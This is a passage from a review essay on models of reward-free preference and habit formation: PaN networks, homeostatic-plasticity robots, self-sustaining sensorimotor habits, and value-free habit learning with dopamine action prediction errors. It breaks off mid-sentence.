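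Neither landscape changed during that last test, so the environment's signals alone did not determine the preference. PaN also comes closest to ordinary reward learning in this test. The experimenter chose an event that triggered a change across the whole network, which is a third factor in Gerstner's terms. Unlike the usual reward signal, this change alters the speed of learning without comparing what happened with what the agent expected. Still, anyone who could trigger it could steer the network.

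### Self-supervised behaviour

Li proposes a category for agents like PaN, called self-supervised behaviour. The name comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting parts of its own input. An agent in this category has three features:

1. It updates itself using an internal, local loss, and the environment does not define an overall score for it to maximise.
2. It runs on its own and keeps learning as circumstances change, without direction from outside.
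3. It shows apparent goals that it has selected itself, and it can get better at achieving them.

Li proposes a new category because reinforcement learning and active inference both assume that actions serve to optimise something. Li argues that animal behaviour is so varied that useful behaviour may not require such optimisation, beyond what survival and reproduction demand. PaN is meant as one example of the category, and Li doesn't think its energy function or architecture is essential.

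A reader can check the first feature by looking at the update rules. The third depends much more on the observer, as the word "apparent" implies. Abel and colleagues showed how easily an observer can attribute a goal to anything with outputs, including a rock. Judging whether an agent is improving also requires a measure, which for PaN is how much signal it collects. The network's rules do not use that quantity as a score.

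"Selected itself" also needs qualifying. In the two-signal test, the networks developed preferences among options the experimenter had supplied, rather than inventing a new goal. The learning-rate experiments also fit the second feature badly because the experimenter kept intervening, which the basic algorithm doesn't require.

Other designs generate goals internally but then optimise them. *Subjective functions* (2025) proposes that an agent could produce its own objectives from expected prediction error, using temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating future reward. Such an agent would choose what to pursue, but it would still need a score to do so. PaN does not compare possible goals in a separate stage, so it belongs to a narrower category than "agents that set their own goals".

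### Is the signal a reward by another name?

Li and colleagues claim that PaN needs no "explicit environmental reward function". The word "explicit" matters because the environment in every experiment contains a rule that turns actions into numbers. The experimenter wrote that rule, the networks mostly came to favour the actions with the largest numbers, and Li regularly calls those actions "rewarding".

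The open field looks at first like a way around this objection, because the network receives changes in value instead of values. But PaN has no memory with which to calculate a change, so the simulated environment does it. A reinforcement-learning agent would also find the two versions equivalent. If V₀ is the value at the starting point and V₁, V₂ and so on are the values at later rounds, the discounted sum of all the changes is

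G = (1 − γ)(V₁ + γV₂ + γ²V₃ + …) − V₀

The second bracketed part is the ordinary return for an agent that receives the values themselves. The other terms are constants that the agent can't affect, so the same policies are best for both versions, and the signal in the open field would work as a reward. Whether PaN uses it as one depends on what happens inside the network.

PaN never estimates how much signal an action will bring, so it clearly meets the condition for reward-free acting. Whether its learning is also reward-free is harder to judge, because a larger signal produces larger changes in the weights, and if that signal is a reward, PaN learns from reward. One test is whether PaN responds to the signal as a reward-maximiser would.

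Adding the same amount to every reward does not change which policy is best. If γ is 0.9 and every reward falls by 0.5, the return of every policy falls by 5, so their order stays the same. Subtracting 0.5 from both levers in the two-neuron test lowers the reward from the first lever from 0.5 to 0 and the reward from the empty lever from 0 to −0.5, but a reward-maximiser would still choose the first lever.

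The equations predict that PaN would do the opposite. If s, x₀ and x₁ all change sign, the energy and the update to W stay the same. The altered box is a mirror image of the original, so the network would hold on to a signal of −0.5 as firmly as it did to 0.5. The noise setting that produced 95.7% for the first lever should now produce about 95.7% for the second. Larger networks would show the same reversal on average if the weights leading out of the sensory layer are as likely to start negative as positive. This prediction comes from the equations, not from Li's simulations, but it would be easy to test.

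*Noise-based reward-modulated learning* (2025) describes a rule that also relies on noise but has an explicit reward. The system learns from the difference between each new reward and a running average of recent rewards. If every reward falls by 0.5, the average soon falls by the same amount, and the differences return to what they were. PaN has no such baseline, and under moderate motor noise it favours the signal furthest from zero.

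The reward interpretation would require a different reward function for each network, even though the networks all face the same environment. Defining reward as the size of the signal, ignoring its sign, would account for the mirrored box. But networks with heavy weight noise avoid the same signal, and sparser wiring or different learning rates shift the preference between equal signals. A reward function fitted to each network would summarise what that network tends to do, and would not be supplied by the environment.

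PaN can therefore reasonably be said to learn without reward in the usual sense, although it does get feedback from its actions. The case for calling it reward-free is stronger than for some other agents described that way. *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (2026) uses the term for an agent that receives no external reward but updates its policy using each action's prediction error as an "internal cost". A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so that agent does learn from a score for its actions. PaN also reduces its prediction errors, but it doesn't assign them to the actions that caused them.

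The remaining condition, reward-free selection, is a matter of degree. No evolutionary algorithm designed PaN's wiring, but the two-neuron networks pulled the signal lever more than 80% of the time in only 32 of Li's 100 noise settings. Anyone who wants a signal-seeking network has to choose one of those settings, so signal-seeking influences the selection. This selection is much weaker than the one that produced Iizuka and Di Paolo's robot, because it concerns only two numbers and nearly a third of the settings work.

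### The reply that reward is a construct

Li answers the objection most directly in the thesis's speculative appendix, under the claim that reward is "a construct". Li imagines a much larger PaN network in which the neurons that receive the signals come after many other layers. After enough exposure to the television series *Friends*, some of those neurons might respond to a particular actor. Their activity would then help sustain whatever action produced it, just as activity in the sensory neuron sustains a lever pull. The network would seek out programmes with that actor, and even more so programmes with several actors it had learned to recognise.

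An observer could describe this as a new reward function, but no one would have written it, and it could fade as the connections changed. Li therefore grants that reinforcement learning roughly describes what a nervous system becomes, and argues that local rules explain how it might develop that way. This is a better answer than denying that the signal resembles a reward, because Li accepts that describing the system in terms of reward can be accurate and disputes only that reward is built into it.

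The experiments support the smaller part of this argument, that local rules can produce behaviour that looks like reward-seeking, but not yet the idea of goals built from learned concepts. Li has tested PaN only in simple environments and has not shown that it can learn useful sensory representations, let alone neurons that respond to a particular actor. PaN also lacks associative memory, so it can't learn that one thing stands for another. Li thinks recurrent connections, which let activity loop back through the network, will almost certainly be necessary for learning sequences.

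Pain is a harder problem and remains unsolved. A reinforcement-learning agent receives observations and rewards separately, so it can observe a bright lamp and receive a reward of −1 for turning it on. PaN has only one kind of input, whose strength both conveys information and determines how attractive the input is. If the mirror-image argument is right, representing harm with a negative number would not help, because the two-neuron network would seek negative inputs too.

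Li suggests looking for an action that an animal avoids even while exploring, which would indicate that something actively inhibits the action. PaN's exploration phases have no such inhibition. Li proposes either a faster activity learning rate for the neurons that carry pain signals or local learning rules that could produce inhibitory circuits.

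## How can a preference sustain itself?

A PaN network keeps pulling one lever until noise wears its preference away. In other models, the behaviour maintains the conditions for its own repetition. This can happen if connections change only when neurons leave a set range of activity, because a behaviour that keeps the neurons in range then preserves the connections that produce it. It can also happen if each repetition of a behaviour makes the next one more likely.

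### Ashby's ultrastable system

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In his 1952 book *Design for a Brain*, he described what he called an ultrastable system. Such a system has a variable that must stay within limits, such as an animal's body temperature, and internal settings that affect that variable. While the variable is within its limits, the settings stay the same. When the variable goes outside its limits, the settings keep changing until it returns and stays there.

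Suppose a heating controller has to keep a room between 15 and 25 degrees. Each minute it changes the temperature by k times the gap between the current temperature and 20 degrees. If k is 0.5 and the room starts at 21 degrees, the gap grows from 1 degree to 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and then 5.1, which is outside the limits. The controller then picks a new k at random. If it picks 0.2, the room keeps getting hotter and the controller picks again. If it picks −0.5, the gap halves every minute, the room returns to its limits, and k stays at −0.5.

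The controller doesn't look for the best setting. It keeps the first one that holds the temperature, even if another would work faster.

Ashby's scheme still has something like a crude reward, because a single check tests whether the whole system is within its limits. Ezequiel Di Paolo's 2000 model of simulated robots instead checks each neuron separately. A neuron's incoming connections change only when its activity leaves a set range, and the changes push the activity back into range, a mechanism called homeostatic plasticity. An evolutionary algorithm selected robots that approached a light while keeping their neurons in range. When Di Paolo then disrupted a robot's senses, for example by inverting its visual field, its neurons left their ranges and its connections began to change. In some robots, the changes continued until the neurons settled and the robot was approaching the light again,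 although it had not encountered this disruption during evolution.

The plasticity rule does not refer to the light. In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) attribute the robot's recovery to an evolved link between approaching the light and keeping neural activity in range. Without that link, the neurons could settle while the robot drove in the wrong direction.

### Two lights and two ranges of activity

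Iizuka and Di Paolo extended this model by giving neurons two ranges, one for each kind of light. Their robot has ten neurons, all connected to one another. Four receive input from the light sensors, two drive the wheels, and the other four are internal.

Each neuron has a firing rate between 0 and 1. An internal neuron's incoming connections stay fixed while its rate is between 0.15 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.85. For half of the internal neurons, the lower range is paired with light B and the upper range with light A. For the other half, the pairing is reversed. The sensory and motor neurons each have only one range, so that the design doesn't determine how the robot moves.

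The weight of each connection changes by

Δw = η · z₁ · p(z₂)

where z₁ is the firing rate of the sending neuron, z₂ is the firing rate of the receiving neuron, and η is a constant that evolution set separately for each connection and that is never negative. The function p determines the direction of the change:

| Firing rate of an internal neuron | p | Effect on its incoming weights |
|---|---|---|
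| 0 to 0.15 | positive | they rise, which pushes the rate up towards 0.15 |
| 0.15 to 0.4 | zero | none |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | negative | they fall, which pushes the rate down towards 0.4 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | positive | they rise, which pushes the rate up towards 0.6 |
| 0.6 to 0.85 | zero | none |
| 0.85 to 1 | negative | they fall, which pushes the rate down towards 0.85 |

The rule is local. Unlike the simple Hebbian rule, it can't strengthen connections without limit, because it weakens the inputs of a neuron that fires too much.

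A neuron firing at 0.48 drifts down to 0.4, and one firing at 0.52 drifts up to 0.6. So a disturbance that pushes a neuron past 0.5 can move it into its other range, where its connections stop changing again.

If approaching light A produces sensory input that keeps the internal neurons in their A ranges, the weights stay fixed, so the same wiring takes the robot to light A next time. Iizuka and Di Paolo call a state that changes the weights "tension" and a state that leaves them alone "satisfaction". They took the idea from Spinoza, who held that each thing strives to persevere in its being. In the model, the two words refer only to whether the weights are changing.

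Evolution had to link each light to its ranges. At every time step, a candidate received one point for each neuron in the target light's range, nothing for each neuron in the other light's range, and half a point for each neuron elsewhere. The algorithm averaged these points and multiplied the average by the score for approaching the light. A candidate that reached the right light with its neurons in the wrong ranges therefore lost much of its score.

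Iizuka and Di Paolo found it easy to evolve robots that approached both lights, but harder to evolve one whose neurons also stayed in the ranges matching the light it approached. Even in the one robot they went on to study, one or two internal neurons sometimes stayed in their A ranges when it approached light B.

### A hundred pairs of lights

In the main test both lights shone steadily, so nothing marked either one as the target. The robot met 100 pairs of lights in a row. It approached light B for about the first 25 pairs, then light A for about 35, and switched four times in all. A robot that chose by coin toss would have switched about 50 times.

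Four switches is more than usual for this robot. Over 100 separate runs of the same length, it switched 1.16 times on average, counting a switch only when a sustained series of visits to one light gave way to a sustained series of visits to another.

Iizuka and Di Paolo then replayed the sequence and froze the weights, after the 20th pair in one test and after the 50th in another. In both tests, the robot kept approaching the light it had favoured before the freeze through the 100th pair. The robot with plasticity did switch later in the same sequence, which makes the result more persuasive than the two frozen runs alone. If switches are independent and happen at the robot's average rate, runs of 80 and 50 pairs would both pass without a switch about one time in five.

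Iizuka and Di Paolo acknowledge that networks of this kind can sometimes switch between patterns of activity without any change in their weights. They conclude only that such switches weren't common in the examples they explored.

Another robot model connects plasticity with changes in commitment. In *Self-Organized Criticality, Plasticity and Sensorimotor Coupling*, Aguilera, Barandiaran and colleagues (2015) studied an agent in a behavioural preference task. Detrended fluctuation analysis showed that, with plasticity, the agent's fluctuations came close to 1/f noise, in which fluctuations are related across many time scales. Agents without plasticity were either "committed", with fluctuations like a series of unrelated random numbers, or "pliable", with fluctuations like a random walk. This fits the idea that plasticity lets one agent combine commitment with openness to change.

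In the most surprising tests of the two-light robot, Iizuka and Di Paolo took the robot at the 50th pair, when it favoured light A, and removed A while the robot was moving towards it. Light B stayed in place, but for most of the removal times they tried, the robot did not go to it.

The robot could probably detect light B. In a matching test, Iizuka and Di Paolo removed B and moved A to B's old position. The robot was in the same state and received the same intensity of light from the same place, but it found the light. They also removed A and put B in its place, directly on the robot's route. When they made this swap early, the robot still failed to approach B, but when they made it late, with B close and very bright, the robot went to B and stayed.

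Evolution had selected this robot for approaching a lone light, whether A or B. So the robot's recent history could override a behaviour that its fitness score had rewarded. But these tests all start from one trip, when the robot favoured A, which was also the light it approached more reliably. They don't show that a robot favouring B would ignore a lone A as consistently.

Infants between 7 and 12 months old make a similar mistake, called the A-not-B error. They look for a toy where they found it before, even when they have just watched someone hide it elsewhere. Jean Piaget thought that infants this young don't yet understand that objects still exist when out of sight. Iizuka and Di Paolo cite a model by Wood and Di Paolo, also from 2007, that uses two ranges of activity in the same way. It reproduced the infants' pattern of errors, including how the errors disappear with age, without any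 concept of an object. The error may therefore have a simpler explanation than Piaget's, although the model doesn't prove that infants make it for the same reason.

### Where the robot's objective came from

Di Paolo and Iizuka call the positions of the ranges "rather arbitrary" and acknowledge that the light matters to the robot only because selection made it the objective. An animal needs food to keep its metabolism going and eventually dies if it stops finding any, whereas the robot's neurons could stay within their ranges without any light if some other input happened to keep them there. Iizuka and Di Paolo suggest that a better model would let the ranges develop from the agent's activity. In their view, such an agent would create its own goals instead of switching between two that a designer had provided.

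Di Paolo and Iizuka still consider their robot an improvement on a more obvious design, which they built in order to criticise. In this design, an agent moves left and right beneath falling shapes. An outside signal of 0 makes it catch circles and avoid diamonds, and a signal of 1 makes it do the opposite. After evolution, the best agents succeeded more than 85% of the time. Di Paolo and Iizuka then replaced the outside signal with a small circuit of two neurons that oscillates when no shape is visible. When a shape appears, the circuit settles at a high or low value, depending on where it was in its cycle, and the rest of the network uses that value as the signal for which shape to catch.

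Suppose an agent contains a circuit that sets its goals. The agent gives itself instructions, and an observer might call it capricious. Di Paolo and Iizuka object that the circuit could just as well be in another room and send its signal by remote control, so the agent is still following orders. They conclude that autonomy depends on how a whole system is organised and can't come from adding a part that issues goals.

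The objection about location is hard to accept as it stands. Parts of a brain also send signals that other parts act on, and moving one of those parts to another room, with the signals intact, wouldn't change what the animal prefers. The two agents differ more clearly in how long the effects of their choices last. The circuit settles again each time a shape appears, so catching a circle now doesn't make the agent more likely to catch the next one. But each trip to light A can help preserve the wiring that takes the two-light robot to A again.

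### Is a switch caused by noise a change of preference?

Iizuka and Di Paolo reject fixed attractors as an account of preference because only noise or an outside disturbance can move a system from one to another. They follow J. A. Scott Kelso, who studies coordination in the brain and body, in arguing that such a jump isn't a proper change of intention. A proper change requires the agent's history to have reshaped the attractor landscape "in non-arbitrary ways".

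PaN is a good test of this objection because noise drives all its switching, and Li and colleagues explain its behaviour in terms of attractors. In a system with two fixed attractors and steady noise, the chance of a jump stays the same however long the system has been in one of them. In PaN the chance changes, because the weight W drifts. At a W of 1, only a jolt of more than 0.5 changes the lever, but once W has drifted down to 0.2, a jolt of just over 0.1 is enough. With activity noise at 0.042, a downward jolt of that size occurs roughly once every 100 rounds, while one of 0.5 practically never occurs. (Smaller jolts also add up, so real switches come sooner than these figures suggest.)

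PaN's history therefore does reshape its landscape, as Iizuka and Di Paolo require, but it meets their standard of non-arbitrary change only while PaN is exploring. In that phase, the preference forms because the two levers affect the connection differently. Once PaN has settled on the signal lever, W moves up and down by chance, so the network often loses its preference after a run of unlucky jolts, even though the lever is still returning the same signal.

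Switching in their own robot also depends heavily on chance. Normally, each new pair of lights appeared at random positions, and the robot averaged 1.16 switches per 100 pairs. When Iizuka and Di Paolo placed every pair at the same distance and angle from the robot, the average fell by almost 80%, to 0.25. When they left both lights in one place for the same length of time, it fell to 0.039.

Iizuka and Di Paolo emphasise that the figure never reached zero, and they never denied that random events can trigger a switch. They hypothesise that the robot alternates between committed periods, when the position of the lights hardly matters, and open periods, when that position can decide the outcome. But PaN alternates in much the same way as W rises and falls. The two differ mainly in how commitment changes. In the robot, the firing rate of each neuron determines whether its incoming weights rise,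 fall or stay fixed, while in a settled PaN network the direction of change is random.

The objection therefore succeeds against fixed attractors with steady noise. A theory of preference can still include noise, provided the agent's past behaviour affects how much noise it takes to change its choice.

### Habits as trails

In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) built a model in which behaviour has to keep renewing the traces that produce it, whereas homeostatic plasticity preserves a behaviour by leaving the connections unchanged. They compare such a self-sustaining behaviour to a trail across a field. Walking on the trail keeps the grass down, and the bare ground encourages others to walk there. If everyone stops, the grass grows back.

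The field in the model is a space of sensor and motor values. A robot with one light sensor and one motor has a two-dimensional space, in which each point stands for one light level and one motor speed. As the robot moves, its sensor and motor values trace a path through this space.

The model records the path as a series of nodes. Each node has a position (the combination of sensor and motor values at the time), a velocity (how those values were changing), and a weight, which starts at zero. The model adds a node only when there are too few strong nodes nearby.

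Ten time units after its creation, a node begins to influence the motors. It makes the motor values change as they did when the model created the node, and it pulls them towards the node's position, which corrects small departures from the old path. The model averages the influence of all the nodes, giving more importance to those that are close and have a high weight. The nodes control only the motors. What the sensors receive also depends on the robot's body and surroundings, so repeating a movement doesn't guarantee the same sensor readings.

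The closeness of the current state to a node is

d = 2 / (1 + exp(1000r²))

where r is the distance between them, with every sensor and motor value scaled to run from 0 to 1. At the node itself, d is 1. At a distance of 0.05 it is about 0.15, and at 0.1 it is less than 0.0001. The node's weight w then changes according to

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

The −1 makes every node fade at a steady rate, and the 10d strengthens a node when the robot returns to it. Suppose the robot is exactly at a node for a fraction f of the time and far away for the rest. The average change in the weight is

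−1 + 10f

so the node keeps its weight only if f is at least 0.1, and gains weight only if f is higher. If the robot spends 15% of its time there, the weight rises by 50 over 100 time units. If it spends 5% of its time there, the weight falls by 50. Near misses help too, as long as they are within about 0.054 of the node, where 10d equals 1.

A node's influence declines gradually as its weight falls. A new node starts with an influence of 1, which can rise to at most 2 and drops to 0.5 after about 440 time units without a visit. Because the model averages over nearby nodes, a faded node can still steer the robot if it has no stronger neighbours.

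The 10% threshold applies to a single node, and a habit usually involves many. A robot can't spend more than a tenth of its time at each of ten widely separated points, so on a long route some nodes must fade. But when the nodes along a stretch have faded, the model adds new ones there, and if the robot is still following the old route, the new nodes record the same movements. A habit can therefore outlast the nodes that first produced it.

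Egbert and Barandiaran therefore define a habit as the whole loop of nodes, body, surroundings and repeated movement, rather than the nodes alone. If the surroundings prevent the movement, the nodes fade and the habit disappears, even though nobody has altered the robot's controller.

### Trained habits and habits from random starts

Egbert and Barandiaran first tested whether the model could reproduce a behaviour it had been made to perform. They put a robot on a line with a light at one point and drove it back and forth on one side of the light for 20 time units. When the nodes took control, the robot continued with about the same rhythm and amplitude, and at about the same distance from the light. When they later moved the robot, it quickly returned to the same pattern.

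In a larger test, a robot with two wheels and two light sensors moved around a square arena. For the first 100 time units, one of three training programs drove the robot. The first set each wheel's target speed to 1 minus 1.5 times the reading of the sensor on the same side, so a light on the left slowed the left wheel and turned the robot towards the light. The second added a side-to-side wiggle to this. The third crossed the connections, so a light on the left slowed the right wheel and turned the robot away.

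After training, the robots tended to keep doing what they had been trained to do. Those trained to seek the light still approached it, and those that had learned to wiggle on the way still did. Those trained to avoid the light still stayed away. These behaviours lasted longer than nodes remain effective without being revisited, so the robots must have been renewing the nodes. Egbert and Barandiaran moved the robots to random positions every 50 time units, so the habits also survived repeated disturbance.

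The rule for updating nodes was identical in every case, and it favours neither light nor darkness. The training programs determined whether the robots sought or avoided light, so these robots are a weak example of agents that form their own preferences.

Habits can also form without training. Egbert and Barandiaran filled a robot's space with 5,000 nodes along random walks, then repeatedly released the robot from random positions for 100 time units. It had usually settled into a repeated movement by the end of each trial. They sorted one robot's movements by eye into five groups, including a square path with rounded corners around the light. All five kept this robot within a limited range of distances from the light. Other random starts produced robots that stayed away from the light, or robots with some habits of each kind.

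No reward or evolutionary score shaped these preferences. The random nodes determined part of each habit, and the rest came from which movements the robot's body and surroundings allowed it to repeat. Egbert and Barandiaran chose the constants in the equations to produce self-sustaining behaviour, but that choice didn't favour any particular relationship with the light.

Some of the habits also ended by themselves. In one case, a robot turned in a tight loop that brought it slightly closer to the light each time. Eventually the light reaching its sensors had changed so much that another set of nodes took over. The 2014 model contains no noise once a trial has begun, so the habit ended because of its own effects on what the robot sensed. Iizuka and Di Paolo were looking for a change of behaviour that grows out of the agent's own activity, and this is a clearer example than the two-light robot.

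### Dropping a habit and returning to it

*Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) describes a later version of the model that needs no training or random nodes. When the robot is in an unfamiliar state, its motors move at random. Nodes form as it moves, and if the robot happens to return to them often enough, a habit develops. Under this version's stricter weight rule, a node whose weight falls to zero has no further effect.

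The experiment compared two kinds of robot that had the same controllers but different sensors, near a source that moved in a circle. "Visual" robots had two sensors that responded most strongly when close to the source and facing it. "Auditory" robots had sensors that responded to how fast they were approaching the source or moving away from it, much as the pitch of a siren changes when it passes.

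The most detailed results come from one visual robot and one auditory robot, each picked from ten because it developed a wide variety of habits and returned to some of them. The visual robot followed the source in some habits and avoided it in others. It developed one habit around time 250, abandoned it, and performed it again around time 1,250. These few repetitions kept the nodes alive until close to the end of the run. Another habit lasted from about time 750 to time 1,200 and came back briefly three times in the last 500 time units.

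A habit can persist as a tendency even while the robot is doing something else, if the robot returns to it before the nodes disappear. It isn't clear how common this is, since some of the other robots quickly fell into one pattern and stayed in it for the rest of the run.

In a comparison of 50 robots of each kind, which is less open to selective reporting, the distributions of motor activity were more similar among robots with the same type of sensor than between the two types. Sensors therefore affect which movements a robot can easily repeat, and so which habits can last. In two of the selected robots' habits, the robot circled the moving source at about the same distance, but the patterns of sensor and motor activity were very different. Describing both habits as "staying near the source" would miss this difference.

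### Is a habit that serves no need a goal?

*Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* argues that such a habit has a problem of its own. A bacterium that swims towards food solves its own problem, because it will die without food, whereas a car that drives a hungry passenger to a restaurant solves only the passenger's. The paper likens habits to the bacterium because "the habit needs to enact itself in order to persist". On this view, a habit succeeds when the behaviour is repeated, a standard that no designer set.

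A habit in these models does differ from a fixed program, because it disappears if the robot stops performing it, while a lookup table stays the same whether or not anyone uses it. But depending on repetition isn't enough to make something a goal, since many things without goals also depend on their own activity. A candle flame goes out if it stops melting the wax that fuels it, and a trail across a field disappears if nobody walks there.

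The bacterium also adjusts the activity it depends on. When food becomes scarce in one place, it swims differently, which makes it more likely to find food elsewhere. Goal-directed behaviour adjusts in this way to keep producing an outcome. The robot on the line showed a limited version of this when it returned to its old rhythm after being moved, because its nodes pulled it back towards familiar states. But if an obstacle makes a habit impossible, the model has no mechanism for finding another way to continue it. The nodes fade, and the robot does something else. Egbert and Barandiaran suggest that some habits might reorganise themselves to survive major changes, but they had not yet explored this in detail.

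It is also unclear whose goal a habit would be. Egbert and Barandiaran point out that habits can help or harm the organism that performs them, and that one habit can prevent another from forming. Each cigarette, for example, makes the next more likely, yet a smoker may sincerely want to quit. If the persistence of a habit counted as a goal, the smoker would have a goal of continuing to smoke that conflicts with the goal of stopping. The robot with five habits would have five goals, although nothing in its controller compares them. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether a single habit is enough for agency or an agent needs a network of habits that regulate one another.

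Di Paolo and Iizuka offer another way to separate goals from mere persistence. They argue that goal-directed activity normally brings itself to an end, when the agent succeeds, fails or gives up. Behaviour that never ends in this way may be compulsive, and they compare robots that stay at their targets indefinitely to moths around a flame. By this standard, a robot that circles a light forever is compulsive. But the standard is too strict, because some ordinary goals have no point of completion. A person who stays by a fire all night to keep warm isn't behaving compulsively.

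Unlike the circling robot, the person by the fire seeks an outcome separate from the behaviour, which is a comfortable temperature. If the fire goes out, the person can put on a coat, and if the night turns hot, the person can move away from the fire. A habit that serves no need has no outcome except more of the same behaviour, so an experimenter can't devalue the outcome while leaving the behaviour possible. Such a habit is a stable preference, but calling it a goal would only mean that it tends to continue.

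Egbert and Barandiaran planned to add a need to their model, in the form of an internal variable such as blood sugar that must stay within limits, as in Ashby's system. They wanted to study how good and bad habits form around it. Suppose a robot with this need got its sugar by circling the light, and an experimenter then moved the sugar to a dark corner. If the robot kept circling while its sugar ran low, its behaviour would still be a habit. If it learned to visit the corner instead, keeping its sugar within limits would be a much better candidate for a goal than circling was.

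## Do animals form preferences without computing value?

The robots with self-sustaining habits kept up movements that served no need, but an animal's habits usually begin with a need. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for pellets, and after long training it may keep pressing when it no longer wants them. In the standard account, it keeps pressing because its brain has stored a number for how good pressing is. In a rival account, reward also starts the habit, but the rat keeps pressing because it has pressed so often before, not because of a stored value.

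### Habits as stored values

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons in the midbrain release into other areas, including the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to select actions. In the standard theory, which *The Dopamine Prediction Error* sets out, this release reports how far a reward differs from what the animal expected. For a single action followed at once by its reward, the rule is

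V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the stored value of the action, r is the reward and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket is the reward prediction error, which raises V when the reward is better than expected and lowers V when it is worse.

Suppose V starts at 0, a pellet is worth 1 and α is 0.1. The first press raises V to 0.1, the second to 0.19 and the tenth to about 0.65. The errors shrink from 1 on the first press to about 0.39 on the tenth, because the rat increasingly expects the pellet.

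There is good evidence that dopamine tracks subjective worth. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* describes two gambles with the same average payout of 0.65 ml, one paying 0.5 or 0.8 ml and the other 0.1 or 1.2 ml. When the researchers entered monkeys' dopamine responses to these amounts into a learning model, the model assigned the riskier gamble a higher value. This matched the utilities the researchers had estimated from the monkeys' choices.

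The standard theory connects dopamine to habits by treating a habit as a stored, or "cached", value. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes agents that choose an action by its long-run value in a given context, without considering what they currently need or how the action leads to its outcome. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this model-free learning. A model-based agent instead works out what each action will lead to and what that outcome is worth now.

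Cached values explain why a rat with long training keeps pressing the lever in the devaluation test. The rat learns to dislike the pellets while it is away from the lever, so V is still 0.65 when it returns. Rats with only moderate training, however, press less after devaluation. According to the theory, a model-based system controls behaviour early in training, and cached values take over with practice.

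### Habits from repetition alone

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, proposed that habits contain no value. Their proposal revived an idea from the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who is famous for the law of effect, under which animals repeat actions that led to reward, but who also stated a law of exercise, under which they tend to repeat past actions regardless of reward (*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*).

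In Miller and colleagues' model, each action a has a habit strength H(a) in each situation, and after every choice

H(a) ← H(a) + α[c(a) − H(a)]

where c(a) is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for every other action. The strength of the chosen action moves towards 1 and all the others move towards 0. Reward appears nowhere in the rule. It is close to the simple Hebbian rule that strengthened whichever lever an agent pulled, except that the strength here cannot grow past 1.

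With α at 0.1, ten presses in a row raise H from 0 to about 0.65, just as ten rewarded presses raised V. Devaluing the pellets while the rat is away from the lever changes neither H nor V. The devaluation test therefore shows that the rat isn't using the pellets' current value, but it can't show whether the rat is using an old value or no value.

The two rules come apart once the rat presses again and gets nothing it wants. The table continues the example with r at 0.

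| Further presses | Cached value V | Habit strength H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

Each worthless press weakens the cached value and strengthens the habit.

The same rule makes the agent repeat its choices, because in the model a single pull of the left lever raises H for left. Miller and colleagues point out that animals and people often perseverate in experiments with many choices, meaning they repeat their last choice more than its results justify.

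Repetition can produce a lasting preference even between two identical levers. Suppose a simplified agent starts with both habit strengths at 0.5 and pulls left with probability H(left). The update to H(left) is then α[H(left) − H(left)] = 0 on average, so nothing pushes the strength back to 0.5. It changes randomly until it gets close to 0 or 1, and the agent then pulls the same lever almost every time. Half of such agents would end up on the left and half on the right. The split would be the same if only the left lever gave a reward, because the update doesn't depend on reward.

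### What is left for a controller that uses reward

For that reason Miller and colleagues pair the habit system with a goal-directed controller, which does estimate value. In simplified form, the animal chooses the action with the largest

w · Q(a) + (1 − w) · H(a)

where Q(a) is the action's current worth according to the goal-directed controller and w is the weight on that controller.

Suppose the rat has pressed left ten times, so that H is 0.65 for left and 0 for right. The left lever's pellets are now worthless, and the right lever delivers something worth 0.3. At a w of 0.8, left scores 0.13 and right scores 0.24, so the rat switches. At a w of 0.3, left scores about 0.46 and right 0.09, so the rat stays on the left even though its goal-directed controller assigns the right lever a higher value.

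The habit system learns from every action, whichever controller produced it, so a goal-directed controller that keeps choosing the same action trains the habit that will later replace it. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, a chapter by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, simulates an agent that is rewarded on half of its choices of action A and never for action B, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed controller soon learns that B is better, but the habit still favours A long after the swap, until the agent has been choosing B consistently. The weight on the goal-directed controller falls as the habit strengthens and rises again after the swap.

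This arrangement also explains why overtrained animals are slow to react when an experimenter starts delivering pellets whether or not they press. The goal-directed controller can detect that pressing no longer affects whether pellets arrive, but after overtraining it has little weight in controlling behavior.

The chapter also gives an anatomical argument that habits are not model-free values. Inactivating parts of the striatum and frontal cortex can make rats more habitual or more goal-directed, so the two kinds of behaviour depend on different circuits. But signals of model-free and model-based value appear in largely the same circuits, mostly those for goal-directed behaviour. If habits were model-free values, those values ought to appear in the habit circuits. The argument is suggestive, but overlapping brain signals are weak evidence about which kind of value an animal uses to choose.

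### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

The bracketed term in the habit rule, c(a) − H(a), is also a prediction error, measuring how far the animal's action differs from what its habits predicted. When a mouse first makes a movement in response to a particular sound, the error is 1. After ten repetitions at the same learning rate, it is 0.35. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for this signal in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part.

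In one experiment, mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones. Mostly low tones (5–10 kHz) meant the reward was at one side port, and mostly high tones (20–40 kHz) meant it was at the other. The researchers destroyed the tail of the striatum in 11 mice before training. These mice learned more slowly than 10 control mice and never became as accurate. Killing only the dopamine neurons that project to the tail had a similar effect and did not slow the mice's movements to the side ports.

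A fluorescent sensor showed when dopamine was released in the brains of mice. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose with rewards and dipped when an expected reward failed to arrive, as the standard theory predicts. In the tail of the striatum, which is higher and further back, dopamine hardly responded to reward but rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain.

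That pattern alone could be a plain movement signal. Several tests count against this reading:

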